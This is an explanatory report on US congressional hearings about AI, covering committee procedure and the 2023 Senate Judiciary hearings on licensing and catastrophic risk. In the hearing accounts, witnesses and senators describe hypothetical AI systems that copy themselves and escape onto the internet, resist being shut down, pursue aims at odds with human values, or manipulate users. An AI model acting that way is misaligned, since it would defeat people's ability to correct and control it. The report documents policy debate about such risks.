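# How US congressional hearings on AI moved from catastrophic risk to competition with China, 2023 to 2025

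## What a congressional hearing is and what its record can show

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of US congressional hearings in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. At the best-known hearings of that year, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, senators asked executives and scientists whether powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe and whether their makers should need a government licence. The best-known hearing of 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee, focused on beating China, building data centres and keeping regulation light. In 2026 witnesses again warned Congress that people might lose control of AI.

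Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, either because someone misuses it (to design a pathogen, for example) or because people lose control of it. The most extreme catastrophic risk is existential risk, the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, stop or direct an advanced AI system. Witnesses often associate this worry with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, or with superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

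Licensing would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold, such as an amount of computing power. Export controls are US restrictions on selling advanced chips, and the tools to make them, to China and some other countries. Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject; the 2025 proposals to bar states from regulating AI were called the moratorium. Race framing means presenting AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against China, and it is compatible with worry about catastrophe. A risk witness is anyone who tells Congress that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and such a witness may want export controls as much as someone who thinks only about winning.

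### How a committee puts a hearing together

A hearing is a meeting, nearly always public, at which a committee takes testimony from people it has invited. The committee does not pass laws there. Senators use hearings to gather information, oversee agencies, investigate wrongdoing and draw attention to issues, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of short guides by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff. Planning begins with a staff memorandum to the chair, who belongs to the majority party, on the need for the hearing, its scope, possible witnesses and "political considerations". The hearing cannot go ahead until the chair approves. In the House, the chair must announce the subject, usually at least a week in advance, and state it again when the hearing opens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee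 Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). A hearing's title is therefore decent evidence of what the chair wanted to discuss.

The witness list reflects the committee's choices, because nobody testifies without an invitation. Staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair normally sends the invitation. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they may invite only witnesses who share one view. Staff may also include a celebrity to attract press coverage.

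The minority party gets some of the witness slots, mostly by bargaining. The House Committee on Rules' *Committee Hearings* (2011), a training sheet for members written by Republican staff, says that some committees give the minority a third of the slots and others give it one per panel. On a panel of three or four people, either formula comes to about one. In both chambers, a majority of the minority's members also have a formal right to demand at least one day of hearings with their own witnesses (the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee), but they seldom use it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the House version as a "backstop", and a limited one, since the chair still picks the day and can hold the extra witnesses to the subject already announced. Some House committees treat a single minority witness as enough to satisfy the right.

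Bargaining over witnesses can break down for ordinary reasons. On 8 March 2023 the Senate's homeland security committee, under the Democrat Gary Peters, held a hearing on AI. The printed transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023), opens with a long quarrel about who was missing. Ron Johnson, standing in as ranking member (the minority's senior senator on the committee), had wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Peters replied that staff had asked for a minority witness for a month, that Peterson's name had arrived at 8 p.m. on the Friday before a Wednesday hearing, and that every witness had to appear in person and sit for an interview with staff first. Johnson called this a pretext, suspected an ideological motive and announced that Republicans would stay away. The three witnesses came from the Center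 for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, from Brown University and from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A count of the viewpoints on that panel would therefore include no witness chosen by Republicans, because, by Peters's account, they had missed a deadline.

### What goes into the record, and what stays out

Witnesses submit written testimony before they appear. Senate committees typically want it one to three days ahead and seldom limit its length. At the hearing, each witness gives a short version aloud, usually after opening statements from the chair and the ranking member. Members then ask questions, commonly alternating between the parties. House members each get five minutes per witness, and several Senate committees have similar limits. After the hearing, members often send further questions in writing. These questions for the record and their answers may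 appear at the back of the official transcript with letters and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony.

The written parts of the record are important, though little known. A witness with five minutes to speak may leave a warning about catastrophe in the prepared statement and use the time to talk about chips or electricity. Anyone who watched only the video would conclude that the witness had abandoned the warning. A written answer can also run to several pages on a point that a senator dropped when time ran out. The Senate requires committees to post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days, but AI Analytics' *GovInfo Congressional Hearings* warns users of the government's online collection that the printed volume, with its appendices, can take a year or more. The follow-up answers from recent hearings may therefore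 not be public yet.

A member's questions are weaker evidence than the hearings a chair schedules. Committee staff often draft the questions, and outsiders sometimes do. The House Committee on Rules told members not to be afraid of getting questions from interest groups, and to ask friendly witnesses what they would like to be asked. The only risk it mentioned was that opponents might accuse a member of being "scripted by lobbyists". A senator's question about extinction or China therefore shows that the senator was willing to ask it in public, but not who wrote it or how much the senator worries about the subject.

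Similar caution applies to the witnesses. They are invited to speak on a subject someone else chose, and they want to persuade the people in front of them. If a scientist speaks of human extinction one year and Chinese espionage two years later, he may have changed his mind, be addressing a different audience, or just be keeping to the topic. The transcript alone rarely shows which. But it does record what he asked Congress to do, so readers can compare his requests from year to year.

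A hearing record shows little about money or private meetings. A House witness who is not speaking for a government must disclose related federal grants and contracts, related payments from foreign governments over the past 36 months, and any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The witness does not have to disclose donations from American companies or foundations to their think tank, and the record does not include what lobbyists say in members' offices. Proof that lobbying turned Congress away from catastrophic risk would have to come from other sources, such as spending disclosures, leaked drafts or reporting.

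Political scientists have learned a good deal from witness lists. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and classifies their 755,540 witnesses by type of organisation. It describes the committee chair as the gatekeeper. It also finds that committees call think tanks, universities and government officials at higher rates when they are not considering a bill, and turn more to trade associations, unions and membership groups when they are, because these groups can report how the bill would affect them and help build a case for it. Their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, argues that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape what legislators hear, which gives party leaders and interest groups a chance to influence it.

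The finding about bills complicates any comparison of 2023 with 2025. A committee exploring an unfamiliar technology, with no bill to defend, would tend to call professors regardless of how dangerous its members thought the technology was. If later hearings have fewer professors and more company witnesses, part of that change may be what ordinarily happens as an issue ages. The data end in 2018, so they don't show how far the AI hearings followed this pattern.

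### Who held the gavels

In the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, Republicans held the House and Democrats led the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024) lists 220 Republicans and 211 Democrats in the House as of that December, and 49 Republicans, 47 Democrats and four independents who sat with the Democrats in the Senate. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. When the 119th Congress began in January 2025, Republicans kept the House and took the Senate, and Donald Trump became president again that month. Republicans held the House by 219 to 212 that August and had 53 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Democrats won back both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with at least 54 Senate seats and around 256 House seats by the estimate in CBS News'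 *2026 midterm election live updates*. They do not take over until January 2027, so Republicans chaired the committees of both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026.

The House is a useful check because its majority did not change, so a new majority cannot explain a change in its hearings. Control of the Senate did change parties, so new hearing titles there might reflect little more than new chairs. The House is still an imperfect check, because most of its committees that matter to AI also got new chairs, and House Republicans went from facing a president of the other party to serving alongside their own. That second change can affect who testifies. Ban and colleagues found that under divided government, committees call fewer executive branch officials and more people from think tanks and universities.

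Five committees held most of the hearings that bear on the question.

| Committee | What it covers that touches AI | Chair in 2023–2024 | Chair from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | Courts, criminal law, antitrust, copyright, civil liberties; has a subcommittee on privacy and technology | Dick Durbin (D) | Chuck Grassley (R) |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Communications, consumer protection, science policy, technical standards | Maria Cantwell (D) | Ted Cruz (R) |
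| House Energy and Commerce | Electricity, telecommunications, data privacy, consumer protection, health | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R) | Brett Guthrie (R) |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Civilian research and the federal standards agency, NIST, which also evaluates AI models | Frank Lucas (R) | Brian Babin (R) |
| House Select Committee on China | Competition with the Chinese Communist Party | Mike Gallagher (R), then John Moolenaar (R) from April 2024 | John Moolenaar (R) |

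A committee's jurisdiction partly determines how it sees AI. Judiciary deals with liability and harm, so its members readily ask who should be held responsible when an AI system hurts someone. Energy and Commerce covers the power grid, and data centres need a great deal of power. If attention shifted from Judiciary to Energy and Commerce, the debate would sound different even if no member had changed their opinion.

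The China committee is the clearest example of a committee whose subject frames its hearings. The House created it in January 2023, by 365 votes to 65, as the Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. It can investigate and make recommendations but can't send bills to the floor. Of the ten most recent hearings on the committee's *Hearings* page, from July 2025 to September 2026, nine have China, its government or its ruling party in the title. Only one title mentions AI, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", from April 2026. A witness on AI risk who accepts the committee's invitation knows beforehand that the hearing will be framed around China. Bills on export controls, the AI-related policy the committee most naturally discusses, go through two other committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking.

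### The race before ChatGPT

Rivalry with China was part of Washington's thinking about AI well before these hearings. In 2018 Congress set up the fifteen-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was its vice-chair. Their final report, of around 750 pages, came out in March 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and that China could overtake it as the world leader in AI within a decade. They titled half of the report "Winning the Technology Competition".

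Much of what the commissioners recommended would be familiar to anyone who followed only the 2025 hearings. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands. The dangers they described were mainly an adversary's use of AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance, and American systems too unreliable to trust in battle. They also asked for a clear statement that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools bound for China.

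The language of a race extended beyond Republicans and defence specialists. In his opening statement on 8 March 2023, Peters, a Democrat, told his committee that adversaries such as the Chinese government were "racing to be the world leaders" in AI and that the United States had to be at the forefront. One of his three witnesses, Jason Matheny of RAND, had been a member of Schmidt's commission. Peters also listed risks, including algorithms that nobody can explain, biased decisions, deepfakes and workers losing their jobs. He did not list the risk of people losing control of an AI system, which reached Senate hearings two months later.

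## March to July 2023: licensing, extinction and the first hearings after ChatGPT

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, warned of mass death at the hearing of 8 March 2023, which Republican senators boycotted. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the country was unprepared for AI that could help people build new cyber weapons, spread disinformation on a large scale or design advanced biological weapons. When Peters asked about biotoxins and chemical weapons, Matheny replied that people could construct pathogens more virulent or transmissible than any found in nature, and that AI might make the work much quicker. He was particularly worried about China, which he said had invested in biological weapons in the past. He asked the government to consider a regulatory framework, spend more on biosecurity, and think about tracking where the most powerful computing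 hardware goes and how people use it.

The other two witnesses talked mostly about harm that had already happened. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a Michigan system that wrongly flagged up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent and drove some claimants into bankruptcy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told senators about a hiring algorithm that learned from a company's biased records and began rejecting women. Senators asked about bias, transparency, skills and elections. Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent, spoke of competing with Beijing "to win the AI race" and asked whether American values were an advantage. Matheny thought they were, because they attract foreign scientists and allies.

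Matheny also suggested caution about open-sourcing large language models, which means publishing them so that anyone can download and alter them. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, seemed to take this as a point about transparency. He said open-sourcing was one way to achieve it, but four months later he asked witnesses how dangerous the practice was.

People often credit two public statements with bringing catastrophic risk to Congress's attention. In late March, between the hearing on 8 March and the next big one on 16 May, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter. It asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. The signatories, who included OpenAI's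 chief executive, Sam Altman, put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had testified at the 16 May hearing two weeks earlier, so the statement can't have influenced it.

### 16 May: Altman proposes licensing

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the methods behind ChatGPT. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Blumenthal, the chair, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He described the hearing as the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. He also said he regretted that Congress had left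 social media alone and that children had suffered as a result, and many of his colleagues said the same during the morning.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said he didn't know, and that the answer was partly up to Congress. Altman, in his opening statement, hoped for a printing press moment. Hawley's questions afterwards were about manipulation rather than mass destruction. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to predict what voters think and manipulate them, and whether companies could use personal data to hold people's attention.

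That statement also contained Altman's best-known proposal, that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities". He gave the details in response to questions from several senators. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors to check whether models met those standards.

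Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the capabilities themselves, which he considered harder but more accurate. When Ossoff pushed him for examples, he suggested the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He thought less capable models, open-source projects and start-ups could go ahead under lighter rules.

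Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and she pointed out that making companies label fake images did not require one. Altman agreed, and told her that licensing was for the approach to AGI rather than for what models could do at the time. Most of the senators, however, were asking him about existing systems.

Senators from both parties supported the idea of a licensing agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had proposed his own digital regulator, made the same comparison. Graham asked all three witnesses whether they wanted an agency. Altman and Marcus did, but Montgomery did not, and Graham told her he couldn't understand how anyone could oppose an agency for what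 might be the most transformative technology ever.

### Alternatives and objections in May

Montgomery proposed IBM's alternative, which she called precision regulation. Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the uses most dangerous to people. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the system's effects, including bias, and attest that they had done so. Montgomery said the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, took much the same approach. She said existing regulators could start at once, and worried that a debate about a new agency might delay regulation. When asked about licences, she conceded that some tools might need one.

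Hirono pointed out that general-purpose models are hard to sort by use, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, added that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Under questioning from Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, Montgomery also accepted that Congress might eventually need something more specialised, so her objection to an agency was softer than her exchange with Graham suggests.

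Marcus wanted more government involvement than either company did. He proposed a cabinet-level organisation, a safety review before any product reached about 100 million people, and a monitoring agency with the power to recall products after release. He based the review on the Food and Drug Administration's process, which requires a company to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. He also suggested a neutral international body for AI safety research, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

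Dick Durbin, the chair of the full Judiciary Committee, asked how any international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Marcus admitted that the diplomacy was beyond him, but he thought companies might support a global arrangement because training a separate model for each country's rules would be very expensive. Altman supported him and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to cooperate with, partly because of its power over AI companies and the chip supply chain.

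Several people at the hearing saw problems with licensing. Altman said it could slow American companies enough for China or someone else to overtake them, and could impose costs that OpenAI could bear but a start-up could not. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules keep out small competitors but otherwise change little. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they regulate, and preferred to let people sue AI companies in federal court. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that company scientists would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

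Some suspected from the start that OpenAI might want rules to protect its own position, though nobody put it to Altman that bluntly. Booker came closest when he asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the leading models. Altman saw dangers but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer developers to watch. He also said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. By May 2025, when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, he no longer supported licensing and opposed requiring government approval before release.

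### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal raised the question of extinction, apparently through a misunderstanding. He quoted a line Altman had written in 2015, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Blumenthal said that was his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman for his. Altman replied that GPT-4 was a tool that was good at tasks, and that it would eliminate some jobs entirely but the jobs of the future would be better. Montgomery also talked about jobs, and about IBM's training programmes.

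Marcus also answered the question about employment, saying he expected AGI to transform it in perhaps 50 years. He then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that it would be relevant to find out what was, since Altman had never said. When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley's turn began.

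Altman neither repeated the line about humanity's existence nor withdrew it. No senator asked him how AI could end humanity or how likely he thought it was. Blumenthal may have known what Altman meant and chosen the subject that voters would recognise. Towards the end of the hearing, he said that he had talked to Altman privately, and that the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated.

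Kennedy was the only other senator to mention AI killing everyone. He asked the witnesses to assume three things: that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush into regulating it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everybody, deliberately or not. Altman proposed his tests for self-copying models in direct response to the third assumption, and Kennedy asked him to send more information.

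### What the senators spent the morning on

Thirteen senators questioned the witnesses. By a rough count, six raised elections or disinformation. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and the tweet sent voters to a made-up address on Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and she asked who would pay musicians. She and Ossoff also asked about privacy, and Altman said people should be able to keep their data out of training. Ossoff warned Altman about children's safety. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked how well the models worked in languages other than English. Booker spent most of his time on corporate power.

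Blumenthal spent his first round of questions on jobs. Hawley returned to the subject at the end, noting reports that IBM might replace 7,800 workers because of AI. Job losses came first on a list of harms he had kept during the hearing, which didn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. The other harms were invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and the degradation of free elections.

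Marcus observed that participants had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He wanted people to prepare for machines that could do more than hold a conversation, though he did not think the technology had reached that point. Altman agreed that the hearing had focused mostly on current risks and called that appropriate, but he asked senators to make time for long-term risks too, since more capable systems might not be very far away.

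Senators raised China as a complication. Graham told Altman that no world body would get AI right without doing something about China. Coons worried that Chinese developers had to build the Communist Party's values into their systems, and he wanted American systems to strengthen open societies. Blumenthal said that threats from adversaries were real and urgent and that there had been many classified briefings on them, but that the subcommittee would not deal with them that day. When he complained that the United States was behind, he was referring to Europe's lead in regulation.

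The senators and witnesses discussed the pause letter for a few minutes near the end, when Hawley asked whether its signatories were right. Marcus had signed it but did not argue for its main demand. He said that it covered only systems beyond GPT-4 and that he had wanted to draw attention to the problem. He would instead hold back deployment to huge numbers of people until the developer could show that the system was safe. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that audits and safety standards were more useful than a pause of fixed length. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal said that adversaries would carry on regardless, and Booker said that nobody had the power to enforce a stop. Blumenthal also submitted for the appendix a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter, dated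 the day before the hearing.

### 25 July: three witnesses worried about catastrophe

Unlike the previous panel, Blumenthal's next one consisted entirely of risk witnesses: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The transcript is another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), subtitled *Principles for Regulation*.

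This time Blumenthal brought up extinction himself, in his opening statement. He said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses, held their attention. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears. He wanted a new body to do research as well as enforce rules, so that the country would have countermeasures if a system resisted being turned off or used nuclear weapons in response to an attack that had not happened. His list of possible rules began with licensing for companies doing high-risk AI development.

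The extinction statement came out between the two hearings, which may have made it easier for senators to raise the subject. Blumenthal's choice of witnesses probably mattered more. The May witnesses were two company executives and a sceptic who thought AGI was decades off, while all three witnesses in July thought the worst dangers might be only years away.

Amodei divided the risks into three groups. The short-term ones, such as bias and misinformation, already existed. The long-term ones involved models that might threaten humanity once they became truly autonomous. He used his five minutes on the medium-term risks, specifically the misuse of biology. Anthropic had studied with biosecurity experts for six months whether AI could contribute to such misuse. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public from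 attacks. The study found that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

Amodei gave no probability, and his oral testimony included no results senators could check. He said that US officials who had seen the findings were disquieted. Blumenthal later asked whether the law should require qualified testers, since another company had apparently used graduate students for similar work. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise but was more concerned that the rules be able to change. He compared AI to the early years of flying, when people were still learning what made planes crash and any fixed test might prove to be the wrong one.

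Amodei had three requests:

- The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to the finished models on companies' servers.
- New models should have to pass safety tests, including tests by outsiders and government security experts, before companies could release them to the public.
- Congress should fund research on how to test models, since nobody could yet detect all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely. He suggested giving money to NIST and to the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power for researchers.

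Amodei argued that if the United States kept its technology away from adversaries, it would have "enough breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead. He was using international competition as an argument for regulation, and Anthropic took a version of that argument to the House China committee two years later. Amodei did not ask for licences by name and did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests. But he told Hawley that if Congress had nothing in place by 2025 or 2026, "we're going to have a really bad time".

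Bengio was more worried about AI that pursued its own aims. He said that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that systems like ChatGPT had led them to think it could arrive within a few years to a few decades. The possibility that it could take only five years troubled him because people would need longer to prepare. He said severe harm might come from malicious users or from a system that developed strategies at odds with human values. The amount of harm would depend on who had access to the system, how well its behaviour matched people's intentions, how capable it was, and how much it could affect the world, for example through the internet.

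He wanted governments to act within months. Licences would require developers to evaluate and reduce harm, admit independent auditors and keep unacceptably risky systems out of use. Governments would also speed up safety research, and he thought the world should spend at least as much on it as on making AI more capable. Because some people would break any rule, several secure laboratories would develop defences against rogue AI under multilateral supervision. He wanted more than one country involved in case a democratic government with a superhuman AI stopped being democratic. He estimated that the right regulation might reduce the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but did not explain the calculation.

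Russell had spent most of the previous decade on the problem of control, or how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Part of the difficulty is that a machine can pursue the wrong objective very effectively. He gave the example of social media companies, which trained algorithms to maximise clicks. The algorithms learned to do this by manipulating users. The problem is worse with large language models, because nobody knows what objectives they have absorbed from imitating people. Russell did not think such models were AGI, but he thought they were part of what was needed to build it.

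He supported licensing, a national agency and an international body, and proposed further rules. He said people should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a person. A system that breaks into other computers or copies itself should trigger a kill switch. He also wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

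This last rule was meant to get companies to spend their own money on understanding how their systems worked. By his figures, about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, some ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no government agency could keep up. A company that had to withdraw its product until it could prove the fault would never recur might go out of business, which would give it a strong reason to understand its systems, or to redesign them if it couldn't.

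### What senators asked in July

Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn were the only senators who asked questions. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election, and all three witnesses answered at length. Bengio suggested that social media companies should restrict accounts to people who had proved their identity, and Russell described how someone could generate a separate disinformation campaign for each of a million people "before lunch".

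Hawley used his first turn to question Amodei about Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for at least a tenth of the company. He asked whether Google would build Anthropic's model into its search engine and use it to hold people's attention. Amodei said this was not happening at the time but would not speak for the future. In his opening statement, Hawley had said the "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations control AI and become governments unto themselves. Klobuchar asked about fake election videos, phone scams that imitate a grandchild's voice, and researchers' access to social media data. Blackburn asked Russell about privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

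Loss of control came up in the second round. Blumenthal said the witnesses all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and asked whether countermeasures were possible. Amodei's forecast of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he gently corrected Blumenthal, saying that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not a lot longer. Bengio repeated that it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Blumenthal also asked about "safety brakes" for systems that spread like viruses and about a duty to report accidents, and got agreement on both. When he asked about open-source models, Bengio and Amodei thought most open-source software was harmless and valuable, but that a powerful model was different because nobody could monitor its use or take it back once it was public.

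Amodei had made his request about the supply chain as part of a plan for safety rules, but within an hour or so Hawley had turned it into a discussion of industrial policy. Hawley asked where chips came from, whether the United States should ban components made in China, and what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei said he knew little about Chinese components and had been thinking "in the other direction", about American technology ending up in the wrong hands. By the end of the exchange Hawley was calling for the United States to decouple its supply chains from China as quickly as possible. Amodei agreed that the country needed to build chip plants faster, since they would take five to seven years and the dangers he feared might arrive in two or three.

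Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, thought Americans had slightly overstated the Chinese threat, since Chinese laboratories mostly built inferior copies of American systems. He estimated that about 40 of 50 leading start-ups at an event in Tianjin sold mainly to the state security services. Bengio wanted first of all to agree on basic safety rules with China, while working with allies to develop defences against rogue AI.

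### 22 June: innovation in the House

A month before that panel, the House Science Committee held a hearing called "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". Its chair was Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), an unofficial record on the website Tech Policy Press, Lucas said that perhaps the most important AI question for Congress was how to support innovation so that it served the national interest. He said the country that led in commercial and military uses of AI would have a decisive advantage over its rivals. He also wanted AI to be safe and fair, and asked for proper safeguards "without overregulation". In its charter for the hearing, a briefing paper for members, the majority promised an analysis of both the upsides and the risks.

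Lucas supported his warning about China with a Stanford study that ranked universities by the number of AI papers they published. Nine of the top ten were Chinese, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. Russell's July testimony gives some reason to distrust that measure. He told senators that China was ruining a pretty good academic sector by making researchers meet publication targets. But Lucas also said that Chinese papers received nearly the same share of citations as American ones.

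Matheny testified again in June. In March he had gone quickly to cyber weapons and pathogens, but this time he began with trust and market leadership. He argued that a major AI accident could destroy America's lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. A reputation for safety, on the other hand, could help AI companies sell their products, as it had helped the early aircraft and drug industries. His recommendations still reflected a worry about catastrophe. He wanted risk assessments before the training of very large models, and research on controls inside chips that would prevent anyone from training large models without safeguards. He also wanted companies to report the largest training runs, for example those involving more than 10^26 calculations. None of his recommendations required a licence, and he said he was keeping to actions within the committee's jurisdiction.

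Two of the other four witnesses, Shahin Farshchi and Clément Delangue, were connected through business. Farshchi was a partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that had led the latest funding round for Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform where Delangue was chief executive. Farshchi worried that Google, Amazon and Microsoft would dominate AI because the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. He asked Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource so that smaller competitors could get computing power. Amodei asked for the same programme a month later, so that more researchers could study the risks. Delangue argued that open science and open source were critical to keeping the US lead. Bengio would tell the Senate almost the opposite about the most powerful models.

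Dewey Murdick, who ran a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, wrote in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) that Congress had to balance moving faster, stopping authoritarian governments from misusing the technology, and keeping users safe. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, noted in her opening statement that some people had "even posited existential risks", and then turned to research, the workforce and intellectual property.

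### How well "extinction and licensing" fits the period

The two Senate Judiciary hearings were largely about licensing. Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell all supported it, and Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests before release would have had a similar effect. Senators of both parties liked the idea. But the first bill Blumenthal and Hawley introduced, between the May and July hearings, was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The bill followed Hawley's preference for lawsuits as the remedy, and it came more from regret about social media than from fear of superintelligence.

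Extinction came up only briefly before July. In May it appeared in one quotation and one colourful hypothesis, and in June in half a sentence of Lofgren's opening. In July the chair and all the witnesses treated catastrophe as a main subject, but only four senators asked questions, instead of thirteen. Many members were flying back to Washington that day, so the low attendance may not reflect a lack of interest. Even those four spent much of their time on elections, privacy and the power of large companies. Blumenthal and the witnesses took catastrophe seriously, but the transcripts contain little evidence that most of their colleagues were thinking about it.

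The phrase hardly describes the House. On 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, a Republican-led subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already held a hearing titled *Economic Danger Zone: How America Competes to Win the Future Versus China* (2023), though it is unclear from the title how much of the hearing concerned AI. The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?* (2023), held on the same day as Peters's hearing, had a more neutral title. Treating the two Judiciary hearings as typical of Congress in 2023 therefore overstates how much Congress changed afterwards.

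## September 2023 to December 2024: licensing stalls and competition gains ground

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for a law that would create a licensing system. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023). Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to work on language models like GPT-4 or to develop face recognition and other high-risk applications (WIRED, *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License*, 2023). To get one, they would have to test their models for potential harm before deployment and disclose what went wrong after launch.

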